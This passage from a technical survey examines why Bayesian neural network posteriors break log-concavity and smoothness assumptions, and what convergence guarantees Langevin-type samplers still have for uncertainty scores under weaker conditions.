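Each valley follows the curve $ab = 1$, on which the network fits the example exactly. Only the prior distinguishes the points on this curve, and it does so weakly: the density at $(2, \tfrac12)$ is still about a third of the density at $(1,1)$. The points $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ both lie on the curve and have equal density. At their midpoint, $(1.25, 1.25)$, the network outputs 1.56 instead of 1, and the density is about four million times lower than at either point. A log-concave density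 would be at least as high at the midpoint as at the two points, so each valley violates log-concavity on its own.

The upper curvature bound fails as well. The curvature in the direction of $a$ is $\lambda + b^2/\sigma^2$, which is 101 at $b = 1$ and 10,001 at $b = 10$. No finite $\beta$ bounds this curvature for every $b$, so $V$ is not smooth.

### Interchangeable hidden units

The two modes arise because flipping the signs of both weights leaves the product $ab$ unchanged. Larger networks have many more symmetries. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. The usual Gaussian prior is the same for every unit in a layer, so the swap does not change the posterior density either.

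This rules out strong log-concavity for almost any useful network. A strongly log-concave density has exactly one mode, and swapping two units there leaves the density unchanged, so the swap must give back the same point. All units in the layer then have identical weights, and a single unit with larger outgoing weights could replace them. Plain log-concavity would be almost as restrictive, because averaging the weights of all the swapped copies of the most probable network would have to give an equally probable network.

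*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) reports experiments on handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 512 units. These units can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways, and each ordering gives one copy.

A common reply is that missing the copies does no harm, since they all compute the same function and an uncertainty score depends only on the functions. This is true for the two-weight network, where a sampler confined to the half-plane $a + b > 0$ would give the same distribution of $ab$ as the full posterior. *Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2022) gives this view some practical support, since its chains failed to converge to the posterior over weights but still produced highly accurate predictive distributions in classification examples. *A Compact Representation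 for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* also cites a conjecture suggesting that the posterior has a single mode once the permutations are removed.

Even if that conjecture is true, having a single mode is not enough for the theorem to apply. The half-plane $a + b > 0$ contains only one mode of the two-weight posterior, but the valley around it is still curved.

Some networks also have modes that compute different functions. One example is a network with a single hidden unit and a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, so that $f(x) = \max(0, wx)$. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and $-1$, both with label 1. A weight near 1 fits the first example and outputs 0 on the second, while a weight near $-1$ does the reverse. The posterior has a mode near each of these weights, and no swap of units turns one mode into the other.

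With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ again, half of the exact posterior predicts about 2 for the input $x = 2$ and the other half predicts 0, so the standard deviation of the predictions is 1.0. A sampler that stays near $w = 1$ finds a standard deviation of only 0.2 and misses most of the disagreement that a flag relies on. Adding a second ReLU unit and summing the two outputs would let the network fit both examples. The two best solutions would then be $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which make the same predictions because they differ only in the order of the units. Extra units can therefore remove differences between modes.

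### Flat directions

A minimum of the loss is degenerate if the curvature there is zero in some direction. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a degenerate minimum of the loss without the prior. Around an ordinary minimum in two dimensions, the area where the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Around the curve, it shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller leaves a tenth of the area, compared with a hundredth around an ordinary minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses the exponent of $\varepsilon$ to test samplers on networks where its exact value is known.

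They also list common sources of degeneracy. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input. A sampler can leave such a direction unexplored without affecting any score, just as it can skip swapped copies.

Other flat directions exist only because of the training data. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training input, its outgoing weights have no effect on the loss. But an unfamiliar input may activate the unit, and the network's output then depends on those weights. A sampler has to explore these directions fully to get the score right, but it moves slowly along them, as SGLD did in the directions absent from the data.

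### Gradients that grow too fast

ULA can diverge because the curvature has no upper bound, as with the potential $w^4$. In the two-weight example, a run that starts at $a = b = 5$ with a step size of 0.001 overshoots, even though that step size looks safe at the modes. The largest curvature there is 198, and 0.001 is about a fifth of $1/198$. Without noise, the two weights stay equal, and their value goes from 5 to $-7$, 27, $-1{,}870$ and then about 650 million.

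More layers make the gradient grow faster. Hitchcock and Hoogland study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ weight matrices in turn, with no activation function in between. They prove that the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree $2L$ with probability one. The two-weight network has $L = 2$, and its loss contains the term $a^2b^2$. The gradient has degree $2L-1$, so it grows faster than linearly whenever there is more than one layer. With ten layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the highest-degree terms of the gradient by $2^{19}$, or about 524,000.

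With a classification loss, the gradient grows more slowly. If the log-odds are $ab$ and the correct class is 1, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-ab})$. Its curvature in the direction of $a$ is $b^2/4$ at $a = 0$, which is unbounded in $b$, so smoothness still fails. However, the gradient with respect to $a$ never exceeds $|b|$ in magnitude, so it grows at most linearly. With a third layer and log-odds $abc$, its magnitude can approach $|bc|$, so it can again grow faster than linearly.

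Hitchcock and Hoogland collect several results on how ULA behaves when the gradient grows faster than linearly. In 1996, Roberts and Tweedie found a class of densities with polynomial potentials to which ULA fails to converge. In 2002, Mattingly, Stuart and Higham gave examples, including one with gradient $x^3$, in which ULA diverges at any fixed step size. According to Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, the second moment of the iterates in that example tends to infinity. With positive probability, the iterates stay above a bound that doubles at every step.

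Smaller steps do not solve the problem. Hutzenthaler and colleagues fix the total running time and let the step size go to zero. They prove that the average size of the final iterate still goes to infinity, even though individual runs converge to the correct path with probability one. The average diverges because a few runs escape, and although their probability is tiny, their iterates grow fast enough to dominate it.

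Such averages can also be wrong without any visible divergence. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated a related process, whose noise grows with its position, in batches of 100,000 runs with 1,000 steps each. At one noise level, the exact second moment was 1.24, but all ten batches gave estimates between 0.67 and 0.73. At a higher noise level, where the exact value was 1.54, five batches failed with a numerical overflow and the other five gave estimates between 0.51 and 0.55.

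Rare but very large escapes affect $W_2$ far more than total variation distance, so such divergence rules out a useful $W_2$ bound but not necessarily a useful total variation bound.

The divergence theorem of Hutzenthaler and colleagues applies only to one-dimensional processes whose gradient grows at least like $|x|^p$ for some $p > 1$. Hitchcock and Hoogland summarise it as covering any growth faster than linear, which is slightly too broad, since the theorem excludes $x\log|x|$. The theorem also does not prove that a given network's sampler diverges. A run that starts near a mode of the two-weight posterior would practically never reach the region where divergence begins, because that region is so improbable.

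The positive theorems do not cover deep linear networks either, because they usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly. The convergence results for SGLD with shrinking steps also rely on this assumption. Modified samplers can prevent divergence by limiting the size of each gradient step, but this does not make the potential convex.

### Stronger priors

A stronger prior removes the saddle at the origin of the two-weight network if $\lambda\sigma^2 \ge 1$. The two modes then merge into one at $a = b = 0$, where the network outputs zero for every input. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this requires $\lambda$ to be at least 100. At $\lambda = 100$, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, so their product is typically around 0.01 under the prior. The label is 1, so the prior effectively outweighs the data at this mode.

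Even then, $V$ is not convex everywhere. At $a = b = t$, the curvature in the direction $(1,-1)$ is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-t^2}{\sigma^2},$$

which is negative for $t^2 > 1 + \lambda\sigma^2$. No choice of $\lambda$ avoids this. With $\lambda = 100$, the curvature along the line $a = b$ becomes negative only beyond $t = 1.41$, where the density is $e^{-200}$ times its value at the origin. A sampler would never go there, so a developer could replace the potential in that region with a convex one and hardly change the posterior.

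The same repair is not possible with $\lambda = 1$, because the curvature turns negative at $t = 1.005$, only a fifth of a standard deviation beyond the mode, and the sampler often visits the non-convex region.

### More data

More examples of the same kind make the problem worse for the two-weight network. With $N$ examples, $N/\sigma^2$ replaces $1/\sigma^2$ in every formula, so the prior precision needed to remove the saddle grows in proportion to $N$. The data determine the product $ab$ more precisely as $N$ grows, but they contain no information about how to divide it between $a$ and $b$, so the valley gets narrower and steeper without getting shorter.

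In some other models, more data does make the posterior log-concave near the true parameter. Nickl and Wang (2024), in *On polynomial-time computation of high-dimensional posterior measures by Langevin-type algorithms*, prove this for recovering an unknown coefficient in a Schrödinger equation from noisy measurements of the solution. Their potential is not convex overall, but with high probability it is strongly convex in a region around the true coefficient that contains most of the posterior mass.

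They first find a starting point inside the region by solving a separate convex optimisation problem. They then build a surrogate potential that equals the true one near the starting point and is convex further out. Finally, they run ULA on the surrogate. The surrogate meets both curvature bounds, so the theorems of Dalalyan and of Durmus and Moulines apply. The surrogate posterior is extremely close to the true one in $W_2$, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, the number of measurements and the required precision.

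This approach needs two things that a large network lacks. The first is far more data than parameters. Nickl and Wang allow the number of parameters to grow like $N^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the physical domain and $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the unknown coefficient, which must exceed 6. With $d = 3$ and $\alpha = 7$, $N = 10^6$ measurements allow about 11 parameters, up to a constant factor. A modern network often has more weights than training examples.

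The proof also requires the average curvature of the loss to stay above a positive number in every direction throughout the region. At the true parameters, this means that every small change in the parameters must change the predictions. The condition fails for the two-weight network, because moving along the curve $ab = 1$ changes no prediction, and for any other network with exact flat directions.

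Wang, Chen and Chewi (2026), in *Sampling from Constrained Gibbs Measures*, extend local guarantees to models with nonnegative parameters, some of which are zero at the most probable setting. Strong log-concavity fails in this case, so they use an isoperimetric inequality instead. Their theorem still assumes that the most probable setting is unique. They also stress that the starting point is essential, since a sampler that begins far away can take exponentially long even when the posterior has only one mode.

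### Wider networks

Extra width usually makes the loss locally non-convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat fitting the training data as solving a system of equations, one for each output on each example. Fifty thousand images and ten classes give 500,000 equations, so a network with a million weights typically has a 500,000-dimensional set of exact solutions.

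If the loss were convex near one of these solutions, the nearby solutions would form a flat set, because any point between two minima of a convex function is also a minimum. The solution set of a nonlinear system is generally curved, like $ab = 1$, so the loss is generally not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent can still find a solution under a weaker condition, which wide networks satisfy near their starting weights. This helps to explain why training works, but a sampler must also produce the right distribution over all the solutions. Their result also concerns the loss without a prior, and adding a prior can contribute enough curvature to affect whether the loss is convex.

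Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study how width affects the posterior under a Gaussian prior. They start with the two-weight network and add hidden units, so that the output becomes $x\sum_j u_j v_j$. With one unit, the posterior of the two weights is shaped like a butterfly. As units are added, the joint distribution of any one unit's two weights becomes rounder and approaches the prior, and the two weights become less dependent on each other.

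They found similar patterns in larger networks, in some cases using 10 million posterior samples. In two of their tests, the quality of the averaged predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. They take this as a sign that sampling such posteriors is feasible in practice. Their theory mainly concerns fully connected ReLU networks and describes the posterior only near its best solutions.

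Smooth distributions for individual weights do not make the whole posterior log-concave, and the same example shows this. Let $m \ge 2$ be the number of hidden units and $p = \sum_j u_j v_j$ the output for the training input 1. The smallest curvature of $V$ at any point is exactly

$$\lambda - \frac{|1-p|}{\sigma^2}.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of units. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the curvature is negative in some direction whenever the output differs from the label by more than 0.01. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so most of the posterior lies at such points, however wide the network is. At the origin, a wider network has more directions of negative curvature, one for each hidden unit.

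The result changes if the prior becomes narrower as the network grows. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt m$ keeps the prior variance of the output at 1, whatever the width.

| Hidden units | Prior precision of each weight | Convexity fails if the output misses the label by more than | The same in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

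With 10,000 units, nearly the whole posterior lies where the curvature is positive in every direction. The network has so many weights that a tiny shift in each can fit the label, and over such small distances the output is almost linear in the weights. The curvature condition still fails far from this region, so a theorem would need a surrogate like that of Nickl and Wang. The required width also grows with the number of examples. Keeping the margin at ten standard deviations of the output's posterior takes about ten million units for 1,000 examples of this kind.

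Results on very wide networks support the same conclusion. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) reports experiments in which, as the width increased, the mean and covariance of a network's outputs approached those of a Gaussian process, a model whose outputs are jointly Gaussian. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) uses convergence to a simple Gaussian in the wide limit to design faster samplers. Convergence in the limit does not by itself bound the error at a given width.

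McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, prove a result for finite networks with one hidden layer of $K$ units and $d$ inputs. They fix the outgoing weights and give the incoming weights a uniform prior on a bounded set. The posterior over the incoming weights has many modes. For each pair of a unit and a training example, they add an auxiliary random variable centred on the unit's input for that example. Given the auxiliary variables, the distribution of the weights is log-concave. If the network is large enough, the distribution of the auxiliary variables is log-concave too. A sampler can then draw the auxiliary variables first and the weights second, each from a log-concave distribution.

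"Large enough" means that the number of weights $Kd$ is at least a constant times $(N/\sigma^2)^2$. With 1,000 examples, $\sigma = 1$, and labels and outputs between $-1$ and 1, the theorem's constant is at least about 480, so the network needs at least about 480 million weights. Another condition limits the network to about 42 hidden units, so each input must have more than 11 million features. McDonald and Barron add that they could not combine fast sampling with a guarantee of accurate predictions. Their sampling result requires a large network or a weak influence of the data, while their accuracy results use a different prior, restricted to a coarse grid of weights.

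## Guarantees under weaker conditions than log-concavity

Log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary for fast sampling. A curved valley violates it, but a Langevin sampler can explore the valley without crossing a ridge. A weaker condition could therefore replace premise 3 if network posteriors satisfy it and it still limits the number of steps. Some theorems give guarantees under weaker conditions, and a few of these cover neural networks. Most of the theorems contain a constant that can grow exponentially with the height of the barriers between modes.

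### Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities

The usual replacements are isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how cleanly a distribution can split into parts with little probability between them. The Poincaré inequality holds with constant $C_P$ if every smooth function $f$ of the weights satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(f) \;\le\; C_P\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

A function can then vary widely under $\pi$ only if it is steep where $\pi$ has substantial probability. Suppose $\pi$ has two wells with half the probability each, and let $f$ be 0 in one well and 1 in the other, changing only on the ridge between them. The variance of $f$ is about 1/4, but its gradient is zero except on the ridge, which has hardly any probability, so the inequality holds only if $C_P$ is very large.

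The log-Sobolev inequality is stronger. It involves the relative Fisher information, which is the mean squared slope of the log-ratio of two densities:

$$\mathrm{FI}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big\|\nabla\log\frac{\mu}{\pi}\Big\|^2.$$

The inequality holds with constant $\rho$ if $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) \le \mathrm{FI}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)/(2\rho)$ for every distribution $\mu$. In the continuous-time Langevin process, the KL divergence from the target falls at a rate equal to the Fisher information. Under the inequality, this rate is at least $2\rho$ times the divergence, so after time $t$ the divergence is at most $e^{-2\rho t}$ times its starting value.

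Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, turned this into a theorem for ULA. They assume the log-Sobolev inequality and a curvature between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, so the potential need not be convex. For step sizes $h \le \rho/(4\beta^2)$ they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; e^{-\rho h k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_0\,\|\,\pi) + \frac{8hd\beta^2}{\rho}.$$

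Reducing the divergence to $\delta$ takes on the order of $\beta^2 d/(\rho^2\delta)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound in total variation, which limits the error in the score by the same amount for every input. If a developer knew that $\rho$ was moderate, this theorem could replace the log-concave ones, and the flag would have the same kind of certificate as in logistic regression.

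Every strongly log-concave target satisfies the inequality with $\rho = \alpha$, and many other targets also satisfy it. Vempala and Wibisono give the example of a bell curve with a few small bell curves subtracted from it. They also cite Holley and Stroock's result that a bounded change to the potential preserves the inequality, although a change with a range of $r$ can divide $\rho$ by as much as $e^r$.

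This is enough to prove the inequality for many networks. A Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda$ satisfies it with $\rho = \lambda$, and the posterior's potential is the prior's plus the training loss. If the loss on each of the $N$ training examples lies between 0 and 1, the posterior satisfies the inequality with $\rho \ge \lambda e^{-N}$. With 1,000 examples, this lower bound is about $10^{-434}\lambda$, so the resulting guarantee requires far too many steps to run.

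### A barrier between two wells

The exponential can be a real cost and not just a weakness of the proof. Consider a single weight with the potential

$$V(w) = \begin{cases} B\,(1-w^2)^2 & \text{if } |w|\le 1,\\ 4B\,(|w|-1)^2 & \text{if } |w|>1.\end{cases}$$

It has wells at $w = -1$ and $w = 1$, separated by a ridge of height $B$. The curvature is $8B$ at the bottom of each well and $-4B$ at the top of the ridge, so $V$ is smooth with $\beta = 8B$. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for high barriers, gives the average time that the continuous Langevin process takes to get from one well to the other:

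$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{8B\cdot 4B}}\;e^{B} \;\approx\; \frac{1.1}{B}\,e^{B}.$$

With a step size of $0.1/\beta$, ULA settles within a well in about 50 steps, whereas crossing the ridge takes about $89\,e^B$.

| Barrier height $B$ | $e^B$ | Steps to cross once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2 million |
| 20 | $5\times10^{8}$ | 43 billion |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $5\times10^{23}$ |

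A posterior's potential sums the loss over all the training examples, so its barriers grow with the data set. With 50,000 examples, if the average loss on a ridge is 0.001 higher than in the wells, the ridge has a height of 50. The two-weight network of the previous section has a barrier of 49 from a single example. Large networks may have paths between their modes that avoid such ridges, but only experiments can show whether they do.

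Suppose that the network's outputs on the training data depend on the weight only through $w^2$, so that both wells fit the data equally well. For some new input, let the log-odds of class 1 be $10w$. Networks from the right-hand well then give class 1 a probability of more than 99.9 percent, and networks from the left-hand well give class 0 the same probability. Under the exact posterior, the average prediction is 50/50, although each network gives one class a probability close to 1. The mutual information is therefore almost exactly 1 bit ($\ln 2$ nats), the highest value possible with two classes. A sampler that starts in the right-hand well and never leaves it gives a mutual information of almost zero, so the input is not flagged. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because the mean and variance of the samples settle quickly within one well.

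Starting several runs from different points helps find both wells. If each of ten runs is equally likely to end in either well, the chance that all ten end in the same one is 0.2 percent. But the developer's choice of starting points then affects the share of runs in each well, and therefore the score.

| Share of sampled networks in the larger group | Mutual information (bits) | Flag at a threshold of 0.5 bits |
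|---|---|---|
| 50% (exact posterior) | 1.00 | yes |
| 75% | 0.81 | yes |
| 90% | 0.47 | no |
| 99% | 0.08 | no |
| 100% | 0.00 | no |

The computed score can also be too high. If the exact posterior had 99 percent of its probability in one well but the runs were split evenly between the two wells, the computed score would be 1 bit, while the exact score would be only 0.08 bits.

The theorem of Vempala and Wibisono still holds for this potential, since $\rho$ accounts for the barrier. At $B = 20$, $\rho$ is at most about $7\times10^{-8}$, so the theorem requires at least about $10^{22}$ steps to bring the total variation distance below 0.1. At the step size in the table, about 35 billion steps would even out the two wells to that accuracy. The theorem's number is much larger because it grows with $1/\rho^2$, and hence with $e^{2B}$.

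### Dissipativity

Another common assumption concerns only the region far from the origin. A potential is dissipative if there are constants $m > 0$ and $b \ge 0$ such that

$$\langle w, \nabla V(w)\rangle \;\ge\; m\|w\|^2 - b \qquad\text{for every } w.$$

Beyond a distance of $\sqrt{b/m}$, the gradient step then pulls the weights inwards. Within that distance, the condition allows barriers up to a height limited by $b$. The double well satisfies the condition with $m = b = 4B$, and the two-weight network does so with $m = \lambda$ and $b = 1/(2\sigma^2)$.

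Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, use dissipativity and smoothness to bound the error of SGLD. Their main interest is in finding weights with a low loss, but one step of the proof bounds the distance to the distribution that SGLD is meant to sample. For a posterior with $N$ examples and steps of size $\eta/N$, as in the section on minibatches, the bound is of the order

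$$W_2(\mu_k,\pi) \;\lesssim\; (N+d)\left[\big(q^{1/4}+\eta^{1/4}\big)\,\eta k \;+\; \sqrt{C_P}\;\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{c\,\eta k}{C_P\,N(N+d)}\Big)\right],$$

where $q$ measures the relative size of the minibatch error, $c$ is a constant, and the formula leaves out logarithms and further constants.

The second term becomes small only when $\eta k$ is well above $C_P N(N+d)$. The Poincaré constant $C_P$ is finite for every dissipative potential, but it grows like $e^B$ across a barrier. In the first term, the minibatch error is also multiplied by $\eta k$, so a smaller step size does not reduce it at fixed $\eta k$. Since $q$ is inversely proportional to the minibatch size, the minibatch would have to grow like the fourth power of $\eta k$, which in practice means using the full gradient.

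Later analyses improved the powers, but their bounds still depend on $C_P$. *Breaking Reversibility Accelerates Langevin Dynamics for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2018) cites one in which the number of gradient evaluations grows like $1/g$ with full gradients and like $1/g^5$ with minibatches. Here $g$ is a spectral gap that plays the role of $1/C_P$, and the paper describes it as exponentially small in the dimension. Momentum does not remove the slowdown from crossing barriers either. In *Sampling Non-Log-Concave Densities via Hessian-Free High-Resolution Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026) add a further gradient term to a sampler with momentum and prove that it converges strictly faster, even when crossing barriers is the bottleneck. They prove this for small values of the extra term, and the improvement is an additive increase in the rate.

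For networks whose outputs change at a bounded rate with the weights, these $W_2$ bounds would certify a score in the same way as for logistic regression if all the constants were known. But the theorem of Raginsky and colleagues does not cover the two-weight network, because the network's potential is not smooth. In *The Performance Of The Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm Without Smoothness Assumptions*, Johnston, Lytras and colleagues (2025) allow the gradient to jump but require it to grow at most linearly. They also assume that the potential is strongly convex at long range: for any two points $w$ and $w'$ far enough apart, $\langle \nabla V(w)-\nabla V(w'),\,w-w'\rangle$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of $\|w-w'\|^2$.

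The two-weight network violates both conditions. At the points $(t, 2/t)$ and $(2/t, t)$ its output is 2 instead of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the inner product is $-99$ times the squared distance between these points, however large $t$ is.

### Guarantees in Fisher information

Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, found a guarantee for ULA that needs smoothness but no isoperimetric constant. The KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the Fisher information and cannot go below zero. The Fisher information, added up over the whole run, therefore cannot exceed the initial divergence. With finite steps, and $T = hk$ for the total running time, they prove that

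$$\frac1T\int_0^T \mathrm{FI}(\mu_t\,\|\,\pi)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_0\,\|\,\pi)}{T} + 8\beta^2 d h.$$

The same bound holds for the distribution of the weights at a random time in the run. From a typical start, reducing the Fisher information to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\beta^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, regardless of the barriers.

Two distributions can differ greatly even when the Fisher information between them is tiny, although a value of exactly zero means that they are identical. Balasubramanian and colleagues show this with two bell curves of variance 1, centred at $-R$ and $R$. The target $\pi$ gives each curve half the probability, while another distribution $\mu$ gives three quarters to the left one. For $R = 6$, the total variation distance is about 0.25, but the Fisher information is at most $4R^2e^{-R^2/2} \approx 2\times10^{-6}$. It is this small because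 the ratio $\mu/\pi$ is about 1.5 throughout the left curve and 0.5 throughout the right one, and changes substantially only between them, where $\mu$ has almost no probability. Even a sampler that never leaves the left curve has a Fisher information of only about $10^{-7}$.

Suppose a run on this target starts with the left curve as its distribution, and the developer wants a Fisher information of at most 0.01. The theorem calls for about 500 million very small steps, with a total running time of about 280. The average time to cross to the other curve is about 35 million, so the guarantee holds even though the chance that the run crosses is below 1 in 100,000.

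*Reweighted information inequalities* (Niles-Weed, 2026) shows that if the target is a mixture of Gaussians with variance 1, a small Fisher information implies that $\mu$ is close to a mixture of the same Gaussians, possibly with different weights. The KL divergence between $\mu$ and that reweighted mixture is at most half the Fisher information. A Fisher information of 0.01 therefore puts $\mu$ within a total variation distance of 0.05 of a distribution with the target's components in unknown proportions. The result extends to other mixtures whose components satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality.

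This certifies some flags. Predictive entropy and mutual information are both concave in the distribution over weights, so mixing wells cannot give a score below the lowest single-well score. If the sampled networks within every well disagree enough to put that well's score above the threshold by some margin, the exact posterior and the sampler both flag the input, whatever proportions they assign to the wells. In the double-well example, each well alone has almost zero mutual information, and the guarantee allows any value between 0 and 1 bit.

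Niles-Weed also proves that wrong proportions are the only obstacle, since a run that starts with the right share in each well and keeps it converges quickly to the whole target. The difficulty is finding the right shares. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that a run started near one mode quickly yields samples from that mode. According to *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (2025), exact samples from the target would generally solve the problem, but the developer of a Bayesian network doesn't have them.

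Minibatches weaken even this guarantee. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a gradient error with variance $v$ adds $8v$ to the bound, however small the step size. In the bell-curve example of the previous sections, with 50,000 training examples and minibatches of 100, the bound is at least $2\times10^8$. The samples in that example have 27 times the correct variance, yet their true Fisher information is only about 1.3 million.

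Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, allow gradient errors to have infinite variance. They found signs of such errors when fine-tuning language models. Their sampler takes the geometric median of three gradient estimates as a centre and limits how far a fourth estimate may lie from it. It matched or outperformed leading methods in accuracy and uncertainty quantification, but its guarantee is again in Fisher information, which they acknowledge can be small even when the modes have the wrong weights.

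Other work has made the guarantee cheaper. Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, use the proximal sampler. In each round, it adds Gaussian noise to the current weights $w$ to get a point $y$, and then draws new weights from the density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-V(w') - \frac{1}{2h}\|w'-y\|^2\Big).$$

With $h = 1/(2\beta)$, the added quadratic makes the curvature of this inner target lie between $\beta$ and $3\beta$. Each round is then a log-concave problem with a condition number of at most 3, which existing samplers solve with high accuracy. Bringing the Fisher information down to $\varepsilon^2$ takes on the order of $\beta\sqrt d\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_0\|\pi)/\varepsilon^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\beta^2 d\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_0\|\pi)/\varepsilon^4$ for ULA. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ dependence is essentially the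 best possible. *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) has since reduced the factor $\sqrt d$ to about $d^{1/3}$. Reaching a small Fisher information in fewer steps still does not ensure that the samples fall in the wells in the right proportions.

### How hard sampling is in the worst case

A better algorithm cannot remove the exponential cost for every smooth target. He, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions*, report a lower bound that He and Zhang proved in 2025. It applies to any algorithm that can look up the potential and its gradient at points of its choice. If the only assumptions are smoothness and a mean squared distance from the origin of at most $M$, the number of lookups needed to get within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ can be as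 large as

$$\Big(\frac{\beta M}{d\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ stands for an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

Sampling can require this many lookups when the potential has a hidden well. Suppose the potential is flat inside a ball of radius 10, except for one well of radius 1. A lookup outside the well does not indicate where the well is. In 100 dimensions, the well fills only $10^{-100}$ of the ball, but at a depth of around 230 it can still hold half the probability, which an algorithm misses if it does not find the well.

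The bound concerns the worst case, and the posterior of a real network may be much easier to sample. To show this, a theorem would have to use some property beyond smoothness. He et al. give a sufficient condition on the distributions produced by gradually shrinking the target's weights towards zero while adding Gaussian noise. The potential of every such distribution, including the target itself, must have curvature of magnitude at most $\bar\beta$. Sampling then takes an amount of computation polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that grows in proportion to $\bar\beta+1$. For the two bell curves at $-6$ and $6$, $\bar\beta$ is 35, so the exponent is large even for this simple target. A target whose potential has unbounded curvature, such as the posterior of the two-weight network, fails the condition before any shrinking or noise.

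If a target meets the condition, the guarantee bounds the error in total variation distance, including error in the probability of each well, so it would certify the score on every input. The guarantee applies to a variant of the proximal sampler, so a certificate would require replacing ULA with that algorithm as well as checking the condition.

### Theorems for actual networks

Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size and Data*, prove that ULA converges for networks with one hidden layer of any width and any bounded data. Their network computes $f(x) = a^\top\phi(Wx)$ with a smooth, bounded activation $\phi$ such as tanh. Only the inner weights $W$ are trained, and the outer weights $a$ stay fixed. This avoids the products of uncertain weights that make the curvature unbounded. The loss is

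$$\tilde L(W) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(W) + \frac{r}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

and the sampler targets the density proportional to $e^{-2\tilde L/s}$ for some constant $s > 0$.

This loss is a mean over the examples, whereas a posterior uses the sum. For classification with the usual logarithmic loss, the target is the true posterior only if $s = 2/N$, and the prior precision is then $Nr$. The theorem allows any $s$, so it covers the posterior, but it requires the penalty $r$ to exceed a threshold. If the length of the inputs and the slope of the activation are at most 1, the threshold is $\|a\|^2/2$ for classification and $2\|a\|^2$ for regression. With $\|a\| = 1$ and 1,000 training examples, the theorem requires a classifier's prior precision to be above 500, which means a prior standard deviation below 0.045 for each weight.

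With such a strong prior, the network can learn little from the data. Because the gradient is zero at the most probable $W$, this network with tanh units gives no class a probability above about 70 percent on inputs of length at most 1. Smaller outer weights lower the threshold, but the inner weights must then be larger to produce the same output, and the 70 percent limit remains. The network's predictive entropy is therefore at least 0.88 bits on every training input, and the maximum for any input is 1 bit. For an input of length 1 in a direction absent from the data, the mutual information is only about 0.0004 bits, compared with 0.14 bits in the earlier logistic regression example with a prior precision of 1.

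In some cases the penalty is strong enough to make the loss convex. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in absolute value, so the training loss can lower the curvature by at most 0.77 times the largest outer weight. If the outer weights are all equal and $\|a\| = 1$, a penalty of 0.5 outweighs this reduction with three or more hidden units. The older theorems for log-concave targets then apply, with explicit constants. For 100 hidden units and ten inputs, the condition number is at most 2, and about 48,000 steps reduce the $W_2$ error to 0.1 in the scaled units used earlier. All 100 hidden units have identical weights at the single mode, which follows from the argument about swapping units.

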